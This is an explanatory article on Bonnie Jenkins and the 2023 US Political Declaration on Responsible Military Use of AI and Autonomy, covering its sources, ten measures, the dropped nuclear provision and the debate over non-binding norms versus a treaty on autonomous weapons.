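# Bonnie Jenkins and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

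## Jenkins, her office and the announcement in The Hague

On 16 February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague. It was the closing day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. The Declaration is a set of legally non-binding guidelines for armed forces that build or use AI, on matters such as testing and senior oversight. Corder (2023), in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, counted 12 points in it. No other government had publicly endorsed the Declaration when Jenkins announced it.

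Jenkins was an arms control lawyer before she became under secretary. For almost a decade she advised US treaty delegations at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government merged into the State Department in 1999. She worked on binding treaties, including the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the declaration on military AI that she later launched is non-binding. Her 2005 doctoral thesis was about why international instruments against nuclear proliferation succeed or fail. Under President Obama she was the State Department's coordinator for threat reduction programmes from 2009 to 2017, with the rank of ambassador, and much of her work was on securing nuclear material. President Biden nominated her as under secretary in March 2021, the Senate confirmed her that July by 52 votes to 48, and she held the office until 31 December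 2024.

The under secretary oversees three State Department bureaus, which handle arms control and verification, nonproliferation, and military aid and arms sales. The U.S. Department of State (2023) issued the February text under the arms control bureau's name.

As far as the public accounts show, Jenkins was the senior official responsible for the declaration. A bureau under her issued the text, and she launched it and argued for it in public. That doesn't make her its author. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, credit civilian and military staff in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners, and single out no individual drafter. Shawn Steene had first-hand knowledge, having taken part in the work as an adviser on autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's policy office. Chris Jenks,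 a law of war adviser to the US Army, did not take part.

### What the terms mean

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a term that Steene and Jenks insist covers much more than the weapons most people associate with military AI. It includes drones that pick their own targets, but also software that helps commanders decide, systems that merge intelligence data, and programs for payroll, accounting and the promotion of personnel. Steene and Jenks define AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human ...".

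A system is autonomous to the extent that it operates without human intervention after someone has switched it on, and Steene and Jenks treat this as a spectrum. Autonomy and AI often go together but don't have to. A gun that fires by fixed rules at incoming missiles can be highly autonomous with little or no AI. A program that summarises intelligence reports uses AI but doesn't control any weapon.

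The usual American definition of an autonomous weapon system, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can meet this definition even if a human watches and can call off the attack, because the definition depends on who selects the target. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and a missile then finds its way there, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. If the operator released the same missile to look for any tank of a certain model, it would be autonomous, because the directive doesn't count a type of target as a specific target group. Other governments define the term differently, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have no agreed definition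 of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

International humanitarian law, which American officials mostly call the law of war, governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its core rules forbid attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and they require commanders to take precautions. Steene and Jenks point out that the fundamental principles are customary law, so they bind every state, whichever treaties it has joined.

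A political declaration, by contrast, is a public statement of intent by governments. It needs no ratification and creates no legal obligation, and a government that ignores it risks, at most, its reputation. This one does not change existing law. An endorsing state that skipped the testing would be breaking a promise, whereas deliberately attacking civilians with an AI-guided weapon would be illegal with or without the Declaration.

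### The documents behind the text

Very little in the Declaration was new in February 2023. Its oldest source is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also has a procedure for approving weapons that select targets by themselves, so the rule does not require a person to approve every shot.

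Under that procedure, three of the most senior people in the U.S. Department of Defense (two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) must agree before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must agree before the weapon enters service. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles and other objects. The directive defines minimising failures as keeping the risk of unintended attacks at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which expressly does not mean reducing the risk to its lowest possible level by never firing.

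Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, who called the January update "not a major policy change" and said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive instead sets conditions for building such weapons, and the Declaration similarly sets conditions rather than prohibitions.

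(The directive has since come up for revision again. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later a US senator, Gallego (2026), wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about what a rapid update could mean for American and allied troops.)

The directive covers only weapons. For other uses of AI, the Pentagon had its five AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020 and which the 2023 directive reprints in full. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and stay answerable for what the AI does. "Equitable" commits the department to deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" requires that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit the methods, data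 and documentation behind it. "Reliable" requires that a system have explicit, well-defined uses and that the department test it within those uses over its whole life. "Governable" means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that starts to behave in unintended ways.

NATO followed in October 2021 with its own principles of responsible use, which all 30 allies at the time agreed to. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, from Just Security, describes them as the first multinational policy framework on responsible AI. The Cove, an Australian Army site, notes that they were revised in July 2024.

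The Declaration reuses wording from earlier Pentagon and NATO texts. The Pentagon had "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", NATO wrote of "proactive steps", and the November version of the Declaration has "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". The Pentagon's phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" went in unchanged. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, finds only one significant innovation in the February text, a statement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment together in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

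The Declaration therefore required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon was asking other armed forces to adopt rules it had already set for itself. Most of the content was also familiar to NATO members. For governments outside NATO it was a bigger step, at least formally.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments already had a forum for discussing autonomous weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members began informal meetings on the subject in Geneva in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group's main early product was a list of 11 non-binding guiding principles, which the treaty's members endorsed in 2019.

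The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block any outcome. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that a clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument, but that years of talks had produced only modest results. The experts had not even agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The United States was among the states that opposed a binding agreement. It wanted the Geneva talks to produce guidance on how existing law applies, and in 2021 it recommended a non-binding code of conduct there.

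That last proposal makes the Declaration look like an old American preference in a new venue. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), which the Washington advocacy group published on the day of the announcement, likewise traces the motivation for the US text to the Geneva meetings. The move widened the subject from lethal autonomous weapons to all military uses of AI and meant that no government had a veto any longer. In exchange, a text of this kind covers only the governments that choose to sign up.

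UN talks in Geneva have not since superseded the declaration. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to talk for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but with no commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

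### The other document of the summit

The Hague summit also produced the REAIM Call to Action, which people regularly confuse with the US declaration. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the Call to Action at the close of the summit. China joined it, so people who confuse the two texts wrongly conclude that China also signed up to the American guidelines in February 2023.

The Call that REAIM (2023) issued has 25 numbered paragraphs and addresses companies and universities as well as governments. Most of it records what the signatories recognise, encourage or invite. For example, they recognise that they cannot fully foresee what military AI will bring, and they invite states to write national strategies. They also want to continue the discussion. The firmest line is probably that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". The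 Call has nothing like the Declaration's specific instructions on legal review or on oversight by senior officials. Just Security judged the Call "relatively unspecific" and the US text more ambitious, and noted that neither document mentions the other.

Sources disagree on how many governments endorsed the Call. Corder and Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) both reported 60 on the day, while Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, reported more than 60. Just Security counted 57 the following month. The note in the American Journal of International Law also gives 57, citing the Dutch government's list of endorsers dated 21 February, so 57 is probably the number to use. Brazil, India and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the Call. Israel and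 Austria did not endorse it either, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

According to Dutch News, the summit grew out of a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. The summit produced two texts, but neither has legal force.

### What Jenkins told the summit

Jenkins gave her keynote to the ministers' session on the second day, and it is remembered for the phrase "responsible speed". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes her as saying that the United States approached military AI from this perspective, which meant that attempts to gain the benefits had to go together with safe and responsible behaviour under the law of war. She was not proposing that anyone slow down or stop. The Call to Action contains much the same balance. Its signatories warn that armed forces which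 adopt AI late may end up at a disadvantage, and that those which adopt it too early, with too little testing, may cause unintended harm.

She also spoke of an obligation to create "strong norms of responsible behavior". Corder quotes her as saying that military applications of AI "will undoubtedly change in the coming years" and that she hopes the Declaration "can be a focal point for international cooperation". "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2023).

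First reactions were mixed. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst at George Mason University who was at the summit, told Corder that the US decision to take its approach to the international stage was significant in itself. He thought the nuclear clause was important because he saw the highest risk there. The Arms Control Association called the text a positive signal but an inadequate response. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

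Jenkins had left room for changes. According to Just Security's account of her keynote, the Declaration would remain a US document "at this stage", and the United States would continue to seek comments from other governments. This took most of the year. Washington announced the first 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, for a slightly revised version of the text Jenkins had presented in The Hague.

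## What the Declaration asks of militaries

The version of the Declaration that governments endorsed in November 2023 fits on two pages. It has an opening paragraph of principles, ten measures lettered A to J, six undertakings and a closing paragraph of definitions. The measures are things states "should" do, and the undertakings are things endorsing states "will" do. Steene and Jenks's paragraph-by-paragraph commentary is the fullest explanation of the wording. They wrote it to promote the Declaration, so it is a better guide to what the drafters meant than to whether the measures are strong enough.

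### Law and senior oversight

Under measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that after the foreign ministry endorses the Declaration, the defence organisation must put it into practice.

Measure B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that armed forces use AI in line with international law. In a legal review, lawyers check whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully. Reviews are only one example of such steps, and Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. States should also "consider" how AI could help them protect civilians, and Steene and Jenks take this to mean protection beyond what the law already requires. A state complies if it considers these uses of AI, even if it decides against them.

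Under Measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. According to Steene and Jenks, general supervision of the defence ministry is not enough, and officials have to examine these systems specifically, as in the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The commentary states explicitly that the measure doesn't cover use after deployment. Once a system is in service, the relevant provisions are those on lawfulness, care and training. The Declaration doesn't define "high-consequence", so each state decides which applications qualify.

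### Bias, care and training

Measure D asks for "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks explain that the word "unintended" is there because armed forces build in some biases on purpose. Their example is a program that screens people for promotion, which an army may design to favour air defence officers or linguists if it wants more of them in senior posts. That would be compatible with measure D. The unintended biases they have in mind include those about race, religion, national origin and sex. The verb is "minimize" because they regard completely eliminating unintended bias as unattainable.

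Under measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care". The word "relevant" is there because the people who develop a system are often not the people who deploy or use it. To show what care means in practice, Steene and Jenks quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which developers should consider risks from the start and reduce them while still enabling development at the pace the department needs.

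Under Measure G, militaries should train people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. Steene and Jenks describe this bias as reflexive agreement with a machine's recommendation, and they expect a good understanding of the system to reduce it. That seems plausible when an officer has an hour to think, but it is less obvious when the officer has a long list of recommendations and a few seconds for each. The measure sets no minimum time for a decision.

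### Engineering

Measure H requires that a system have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that engineers design it for those uses. Steene and Jenks argue that the more loosely the uses are defined, the more likely the system is to do things nobody intended. A clear definition also makes testing easier, since testers know what to test for.

Measure I covers testing, which should be "appropriate and rigorous" and continue throughout a system's life. Steene and Jenks want more rigour where a failure would do more damage. Some systems keep learning after delivery, so earlier test results may no longer hold. For these systems, states should check that critical safety features have not degraded.

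Under Measure F, the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks stress that the measure is not meant to let anyone outside the defence establishment audit them. Read literally, that excludes a country's own parliament and courts as well as foreign governments. They don't give a reason for the limit, but the obvious one is military secrecy. Far fewer states would probably have endorsed a text that opened weapons data to outsiders.

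Finally, measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended. These safeguards can be automated. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets with AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems, which are safer than a human controller because they react much faster.

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend the word as a way of matching effort to risk, and a word like it was hard to avoid in a text that covers both payroll software and missiles. But each state decides for itself what is appropriate, so an outsider could rarely show that a state had fallen short.

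### The six undertakings

Endorsing states also promise to do certain things after they sign. They will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures, refine them and add new ones where they see fit;
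- take the measures to the rest of the world, without prejudice to talks in other forums.

Only the second of these would let the public see whether a state has done anything. It has no deadline or reporting format, and the Declaration creates no body to read the reports.

### An invented example

Suppose the army of an endorsing state buys a program that combines drone video with intercepted phone signals and ranks buildings by how likely they are to be enemy command posts. A staff officer looks at the list and decides which buildings to attack. (The program and the army are made up.)

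The army would start by writing down what the program is for, such as finding command posts in open country (H). Using it later in a city, or to pick out individual people, would be a new use that the old tests don't cover. A targeting tool is surely a high-consequence application, so a senior official should oversee its development and deployment (C). Lawyers might check whether officers who work from the list can still verify that a building is a military target, and the army should consider adding hospitals and schools to the map (B).

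Everyone involved should take appropriate care (E). The developers should look for unintended bias (D). For example, if most of their training examples came from one region, the program might rank any house with a certain kind of aerial too high. The army's own auditors should have records detailed enough to detect this (F). Testing should continue after delivery, and if the program relearns every week from new data, someone should check that it still excludes hospitals (I). The officers should learn where the program tends to go wrong, so that they don't approve its list by reflex (G). The army should also be able to shut the program down if it starts listing apartment blocks (J).

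Suppose the army then removes the officer and connects the program directly to armed drones. The army would need new tests, new legal steps and more senior oversight, but none of the ten measures forbids the change, because none requires a person to approve each strike. The word "human" appears in them only as part of "humanitarian". Only the opening paragraph mentions "a responsible human chain of command and control", and a commander can be responsible for a system without approving each of its attacks.

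The army would not have to publish the program's error rate, let another government or the United Nations inspect the program, or stop using it if the error rate went above some limit. None of the Declaration's measures bans any kind of weapon.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

The text Jenkins presented in February 2023 listed 12 practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems printed in full in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The table compares them with the November measures.

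| Subject | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Effective steps" so that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; no "only"; new sentence on protecting civilians (B) |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No provision |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | No "all"; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" (C) |
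| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" (A) |
| Care | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" (E) |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" (D) |
| Audits | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Also transparent, but only to a state's own defence personnel (F) |
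| Training | Users understand the system and can judge in context | The same, plus automation bias (G) |
| Defined uses | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | Unchanged (H) |
| Testing | Lifelong testing; a monitoring process for self-learning systems | The same testing; monitoring is now one example of a process (I) |
| Safeguards | States build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Deactivation is now one example of a response (J) |
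| Further talks | Continued discussions, including on exports | Now among the undertakings; no mention of exports |

The revision cut the list of practices from 12 to ten by removing the one on nuclear weapons and moving the one on further talks to the undertakings. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, instead describes it as consolidating 12 principles into ten. The undertakings still include the commitment to continued discussion, although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, writes that the new text abandoned it. The revision did drop the promise to discuss how the practices apply to exports of military AI.

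Depp also judges that every change apart from the nuclear one was either an improvement or very minor, but the change to the safeguards is hard to call minor. In February, states were to build systems that people could disengage or deactivate, whereas the November version calls for appropriate safeguards and gives deactivation as an example. Some of the other changes were improvements, such as adding a mention of automation bias and broadening the opening paragraph from compliance with international humanitarian law to international law in general.

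The February text of the Declaration included "appropriate levels of human judgment," the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, in its practice on care. The November text omits the phrase, though people tend to assume that the Declaration contains it, and Steene and Jenks do not mention the deletion. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, the U.S. government called "appropriate" a flexible term. It argued that computers might perform some functions better than people and that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. Still, the phrase obliged a government to have some answer when asked how much human judgment a weapon needed, and the November measures contain no equivalent for the use of force.

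The definition of AI changed as well. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes the February version, whose list of AI capabilities ended with "making predictions, or taking action". The U.S. Department of State's November version ends the list with "generating recommendations" and explains in a separate sentence that an AI application could guide a physical system or stay purely digital. The new ending better fits decision aids such as the invented targeting program. The February version defined autonomy as operation without further human intervention after activation, while the November version calls it "a spectrum". The November version also states that both concepts are open to a range of interpretations, which probably made it easier for governments with their own definitions to sign.

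### The nuclear provision

Under the second of the February practices, states were to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". On the eve of the announcement, a senior State Department official told reporters that this was one of the key aspects of the Declaration, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023).

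The provision's wording would have allowed AI a part in nuclear employment as long as humans kept control and stayed involved, although DefenseScoop took it as a call to keep AI out altogether. Because the provision included the word "informing", it also covered more than the moment of launch. Officers who judge whether a warning of incoming missiles is real, for example, are informing a decision. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that such a warning was a malfunction and delayed reporting it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the wider network of sensors and intelligence systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, a problem that keeping AI away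 from the launch order would not solve.

In July 2023 Jenkins was still speaking up for the provision. In the transcript of a panel, the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), she calls it "one of the important ones" and adds that her office was working with a number of countries "so that we can actually propose that again". (It is not quite clear whether "that" means the provision or the whole Declaration.)

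Four months later it was gone. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that Jenkins explained the removal at the launch event for the new text on 13 November 2023, saying that consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a more specific explanation, which is that many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them.

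The two explanations are compatible, since an ally without nuclear weapons could well have raised that objection, but Depp doesn't name any government that did. The Blueprint for Action, produced at the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, also complicates his account. It repeats the February wording on nuclear weapons almost exactly, and Su and colleagues count more than 60 countries that endorsed it. Most of them have no nuclear weapons. The public record doesn't show whether the objection had faded by then or the governments that felt most strongly about it stayed out.

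### "In" the loop and "on" the loop

At Aspen, the moderator, David Sanger of *The New York Times*, raised a difficulty with the provision. He understood from people at the Pentagon that they had in mind a human "on" the loop, not necessarily "in" it.

With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until an operator has selected and authorised the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself unless a supervisor steps in to stop it. Mark Esper, a former defense secretary who sat on the same panel, was content with a person on the loop for a ship's automatic gun used against incoming missiles, but wanted a person in the loop for nuclear decisions.

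The February text used neither phrase. "Human control and involvement" could arguably describe both arrangements, but US policy was already stricter. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) cites a White House rule that prohibits executive agencies from using AI to remove that human.

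Sanger also asked how useful a human in the loop is if AI shortens the time for the decision. Jenkins answered that such problems belonged in the talks that the national security adviser had proposed that June among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Nuclear commitments outside the Declaration

The United States, Britain and France remained committed after the removal, because their joint paper of 2022 contains the same commitment. Su and colleagues note that the paper also has a passage on giving leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, which bears on Sanger's question even though it doesn't mention AI. Other endorsing states took on no nuclear commitment through the Declaration. The Seoul Blueprint partly filled this gap, and Pakistan endorsed it. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, as Fortune's *China refuses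 to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

Two months later, China did agree to a commitment, though it was narrower than the February provision. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision but not the actions that inform it, so a leader who personally decided to use nuclear weapons because of a faulty AI warning would still comply. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls the subject "low-hanging fruit", since a government gives up little by making such a statement. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls it an encouraging precedent but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. At a minimum, the commentary argues, leaders would have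 to know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them and have time to disregard them.

By mid-2026 all five recognised nuclear powers had made some statement in favour of human control, as had India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's overview lists none from Israel or North Korea. The Trump administration kept the American position, promising in a May 2026 report to retain a human in the loop "in all cases", in both informing and executing the President's decisions. Russia, which had been the least specific of the five, reported that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But the overview, last reviewed in July, found no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle. The treaty's review conference that year ended without a consensus document, according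 to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Perry World House nevertheless thinks AI may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear questions.

The latest step again involves Washington and Beijing. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons and goes beyond anything in either version of the Declaration. However, this is only one official's account of a conversation, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported eight days later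 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

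## Why Jenkins argued for norms and not a treaty

A norm of responsible behaviour is a shared expectation of how states should act, and it can exist without a treaty. In *Revitalizing Arms Control*, an essay that followed a 2023 Aspen Strategy Group workshop, Jenkins explained why she wanted such norms for military AI. She made several of the same points that July on her panel at the Aspen Security Forum.

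Jenkins argues in the essay that AI has features that make a treaty a poor fit, at least for now. She still supports treaties in other areas. She calls verifiable, binding ones "excellent tools for managing nuclear and other strategic risks", and she counts the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons, which ended in July 2023, among the great successes of arms control.

### What counts as arms control

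For Jenkins, arms control covers much more than formal agreements. She includes joint statements, codes of conduct, crisis hotlines and exchanges of information, and she doesn't much mind whether people call these things arms control. Her definition is hard to dispute, and the main disagreement is over whether non-binding rules on AI help or hinder progress towards a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots thought norms got in the way of a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that the official who called the Declaration backwards also called it "an attempt to radically undermine global effort towards establishing a new Treaty". According to the same note, a non-binding approach implies that existing international law already regulates military AI adequately, an implication I would call the crux if lawyers were debating this.

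If existing law is adequate, armed forces mainly need good habits for complying with it, but those habits would not fill any gaps in the law.

The American position in Geneva was consistent with this. In May 2023 the United States and six other governments proposed draft articles there on autonomous weapons, including provisions on prohibited weapons, precautions and accountability. The articles only restated what existing law requires. The meeting did not adopt them. So the United States had not abandoned the Geneva talks for its own Declaration, but it did not want new obligations from either.

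If the Declaration was meant to draw governments away from a treaty, it doesn't seem to have worked. A clear majority of states already favoured a binding instrument in 2023, and the count in November 2026 was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Nothing in the Declaration stops an endorsing state from wanting a treaty too. A milder worry is that governments may divide their effort. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, notes that the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI recorded this worry. The report described initiatives outside the UN, including the Declaration, as useful but said they risked fragmenting the field and undermining more inclusive talks.

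### Too early or too late

Jenkins writes that governments that agree on rules too quickly may end up "locked in" to rules that don't fit the technology once it has matured, but that if they wait too long, they lose the chance to shape it. She adds that advanced AI can surprise even its own developers.

Norms are a sensible answer to this because governments can revise them quickly. The Declaration changed within nine months, and no parliament had to ratify the changes. But governments can also easily weaken norms, and one of those changes removed the nuclear provision that Jenkins had championed.

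A treaty can be flexible too. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which governments have added five protocols on particular weapons. Many states now favour a "two-tiered" instrument. As Bruun and colleagues describe it, the instrument would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and place limits and requirements on the rest. Neither tier depends on how a particular generation of AI works.

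The Geneva experts have nevertheless struggled to define what they are regulating. In 2025 they were still debating whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, while most states thought it might create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy property. They also disagreed about whether the description should cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them. Bruun and colleagues trace these disagreements to whether governments want a broad or narrow instrument. That suggests the delay is due at least as much to politics as to uncertainty about the technology.

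Mark Esper, the former defense secretary on the Aspen Security Forum panel, raised a more awkward objection for Jenkins. He valued ethical guidelines and had issued the Pentagon's five AI principles himself, but he thought the United States had to move faster to stay ahead of China and that "treaties and documents" would not keep up. This objection also applies to the Declaration, since it is a document. But the Declaration will probably stay relevant longer than Esper's remark implies, because a measure such as lifelong testing applies to any generation of AI. The drawback is that its measures are very general.

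Anja Manuel, the Aspen Strategy Group's executive director, defended starting with voluntary rules even if China stayed away. She argued that the United States was ahead in AI and so had a responsibility to think about how to harness it for the better. She cited as a precedent the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology partly under UN control. The proposal failed, and the first real treaty limiting nuclear weapons didn't come until 1963, but she didn't think the early effort was quixotic.

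The example is better evidence for starting early than for starting with voluntary rules, because the 1946 proposal was for international control, which is far more demanding than the Declaration. Between that proposal and the 1963 treaty, 17 years later, both superpowers built hydrogen bombs. Manuel wanted an "all of the above" approach, with treaties and export controls on advanced chips as well as norms.

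### Verification

Inspectors can count missile silos, but Jenkins points out that AI gives them much less to count because it is a general-purpose technology that spreads through open research and commercial industry. A military application that started out as civilian software may lack the "fingerprints" that inspectors rely on. For instance, two drones could look identical from the outside even if only one waits for an operator's approval before attacking.

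Other analysts shared some of this pessimism. The Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, also sees significant barriers to new agreements. But the main treaty proposals cover only autonomous weapons, so the difficulty of banning every military use, including administrative ones such as payroll, is a weak argument against them, though the problem of the two drones still applies.

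Verification is a problem for the Declaration as well as for a treaty. No outsider can verify the Declaration's measures, and only a state's own defence personnel get to audit its systems. The difficulty of verification therefore doesn't by itself favour norms over a treaty, but under the Declaration a government has less to lose if a rival cheats. The Declaration bans no weapons, so a government that follows it gives up very little, whereas one that honours a ban while its rival secretly breaks it has given up a weapon that the rival still has.

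Some treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, also have no system of inspections. At the Aspen Security Forum, Jenkins named the convention among the agreements that most countries abide by. The Soviet Union breached it with a large secret weapons programme, which a sceptic would take as proof that unverified bans fail. Manuel answered this kind of scepticism by saying that societies keep their laws against theft and murder even though some people break them.

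Jenkins seems to have regarded the verification problem as temporary. "We're not there yet," she said at Aspen about verifying limits on emerging technologies, and she mentioned a State Department fund for research on better methods. In her essay, she hoped AI could help analyse data for inspectors. If that research succeeds, one of her main reasons for preferring norms will be much weaker.

In October 2022, before the Declaration's launch in The Hague, Jenkins had asked the International Security Advisory Board, which advises the State Department, to study what AI meant for arms control. The board's 68-page report came out on 16 November 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board found that AI could improve the early detection of hostile nuclear weapons programmes, which fits her hopes for verification. It also warned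 that AI would probably lower the barriers to developing biological and chemical weapons. The Declaration offers little help with that danger because it covers how armed forces should handle their own AI, and treaties already ban both kinds of weapon.

### Accidents and intended uses

Jenkins was especially worried about unintended consequences, such as those from AI systems that are badly designed or insufficiently tested, or whose operators don't understand the systems' capabilities and limits. Older arms control mostly tried to limit how many weapons each side had, which doesn't address faults in the weapons themselves. She concluded that these risks called for new measures to promote responsible development and use, alongside traditional arms control.

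This is probably the best part of her case. Armies generally want equipment that works and soldiers who know how to use it, so governments have their own reasons to follow such advice. The advice also covers systems that the Geneva talks leave out, such as software that recommends targets to an officer. But armies in a race may skip the tests anyway. Esper told the panel that whoever got there first would dominate warfare for some time, which gives any general who believes him a strong reason to hurry.

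Many treaty supporters object to a machine selecting and killing people even when it works exactly as its designers intended, and more testing does not resolve that objection. The Geneva experts have tried to address it with the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that most states endorsed the phrase in 2025 but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implies such control. The United States considered it useful guidance for complying with the law, but not an existing legal requirement.

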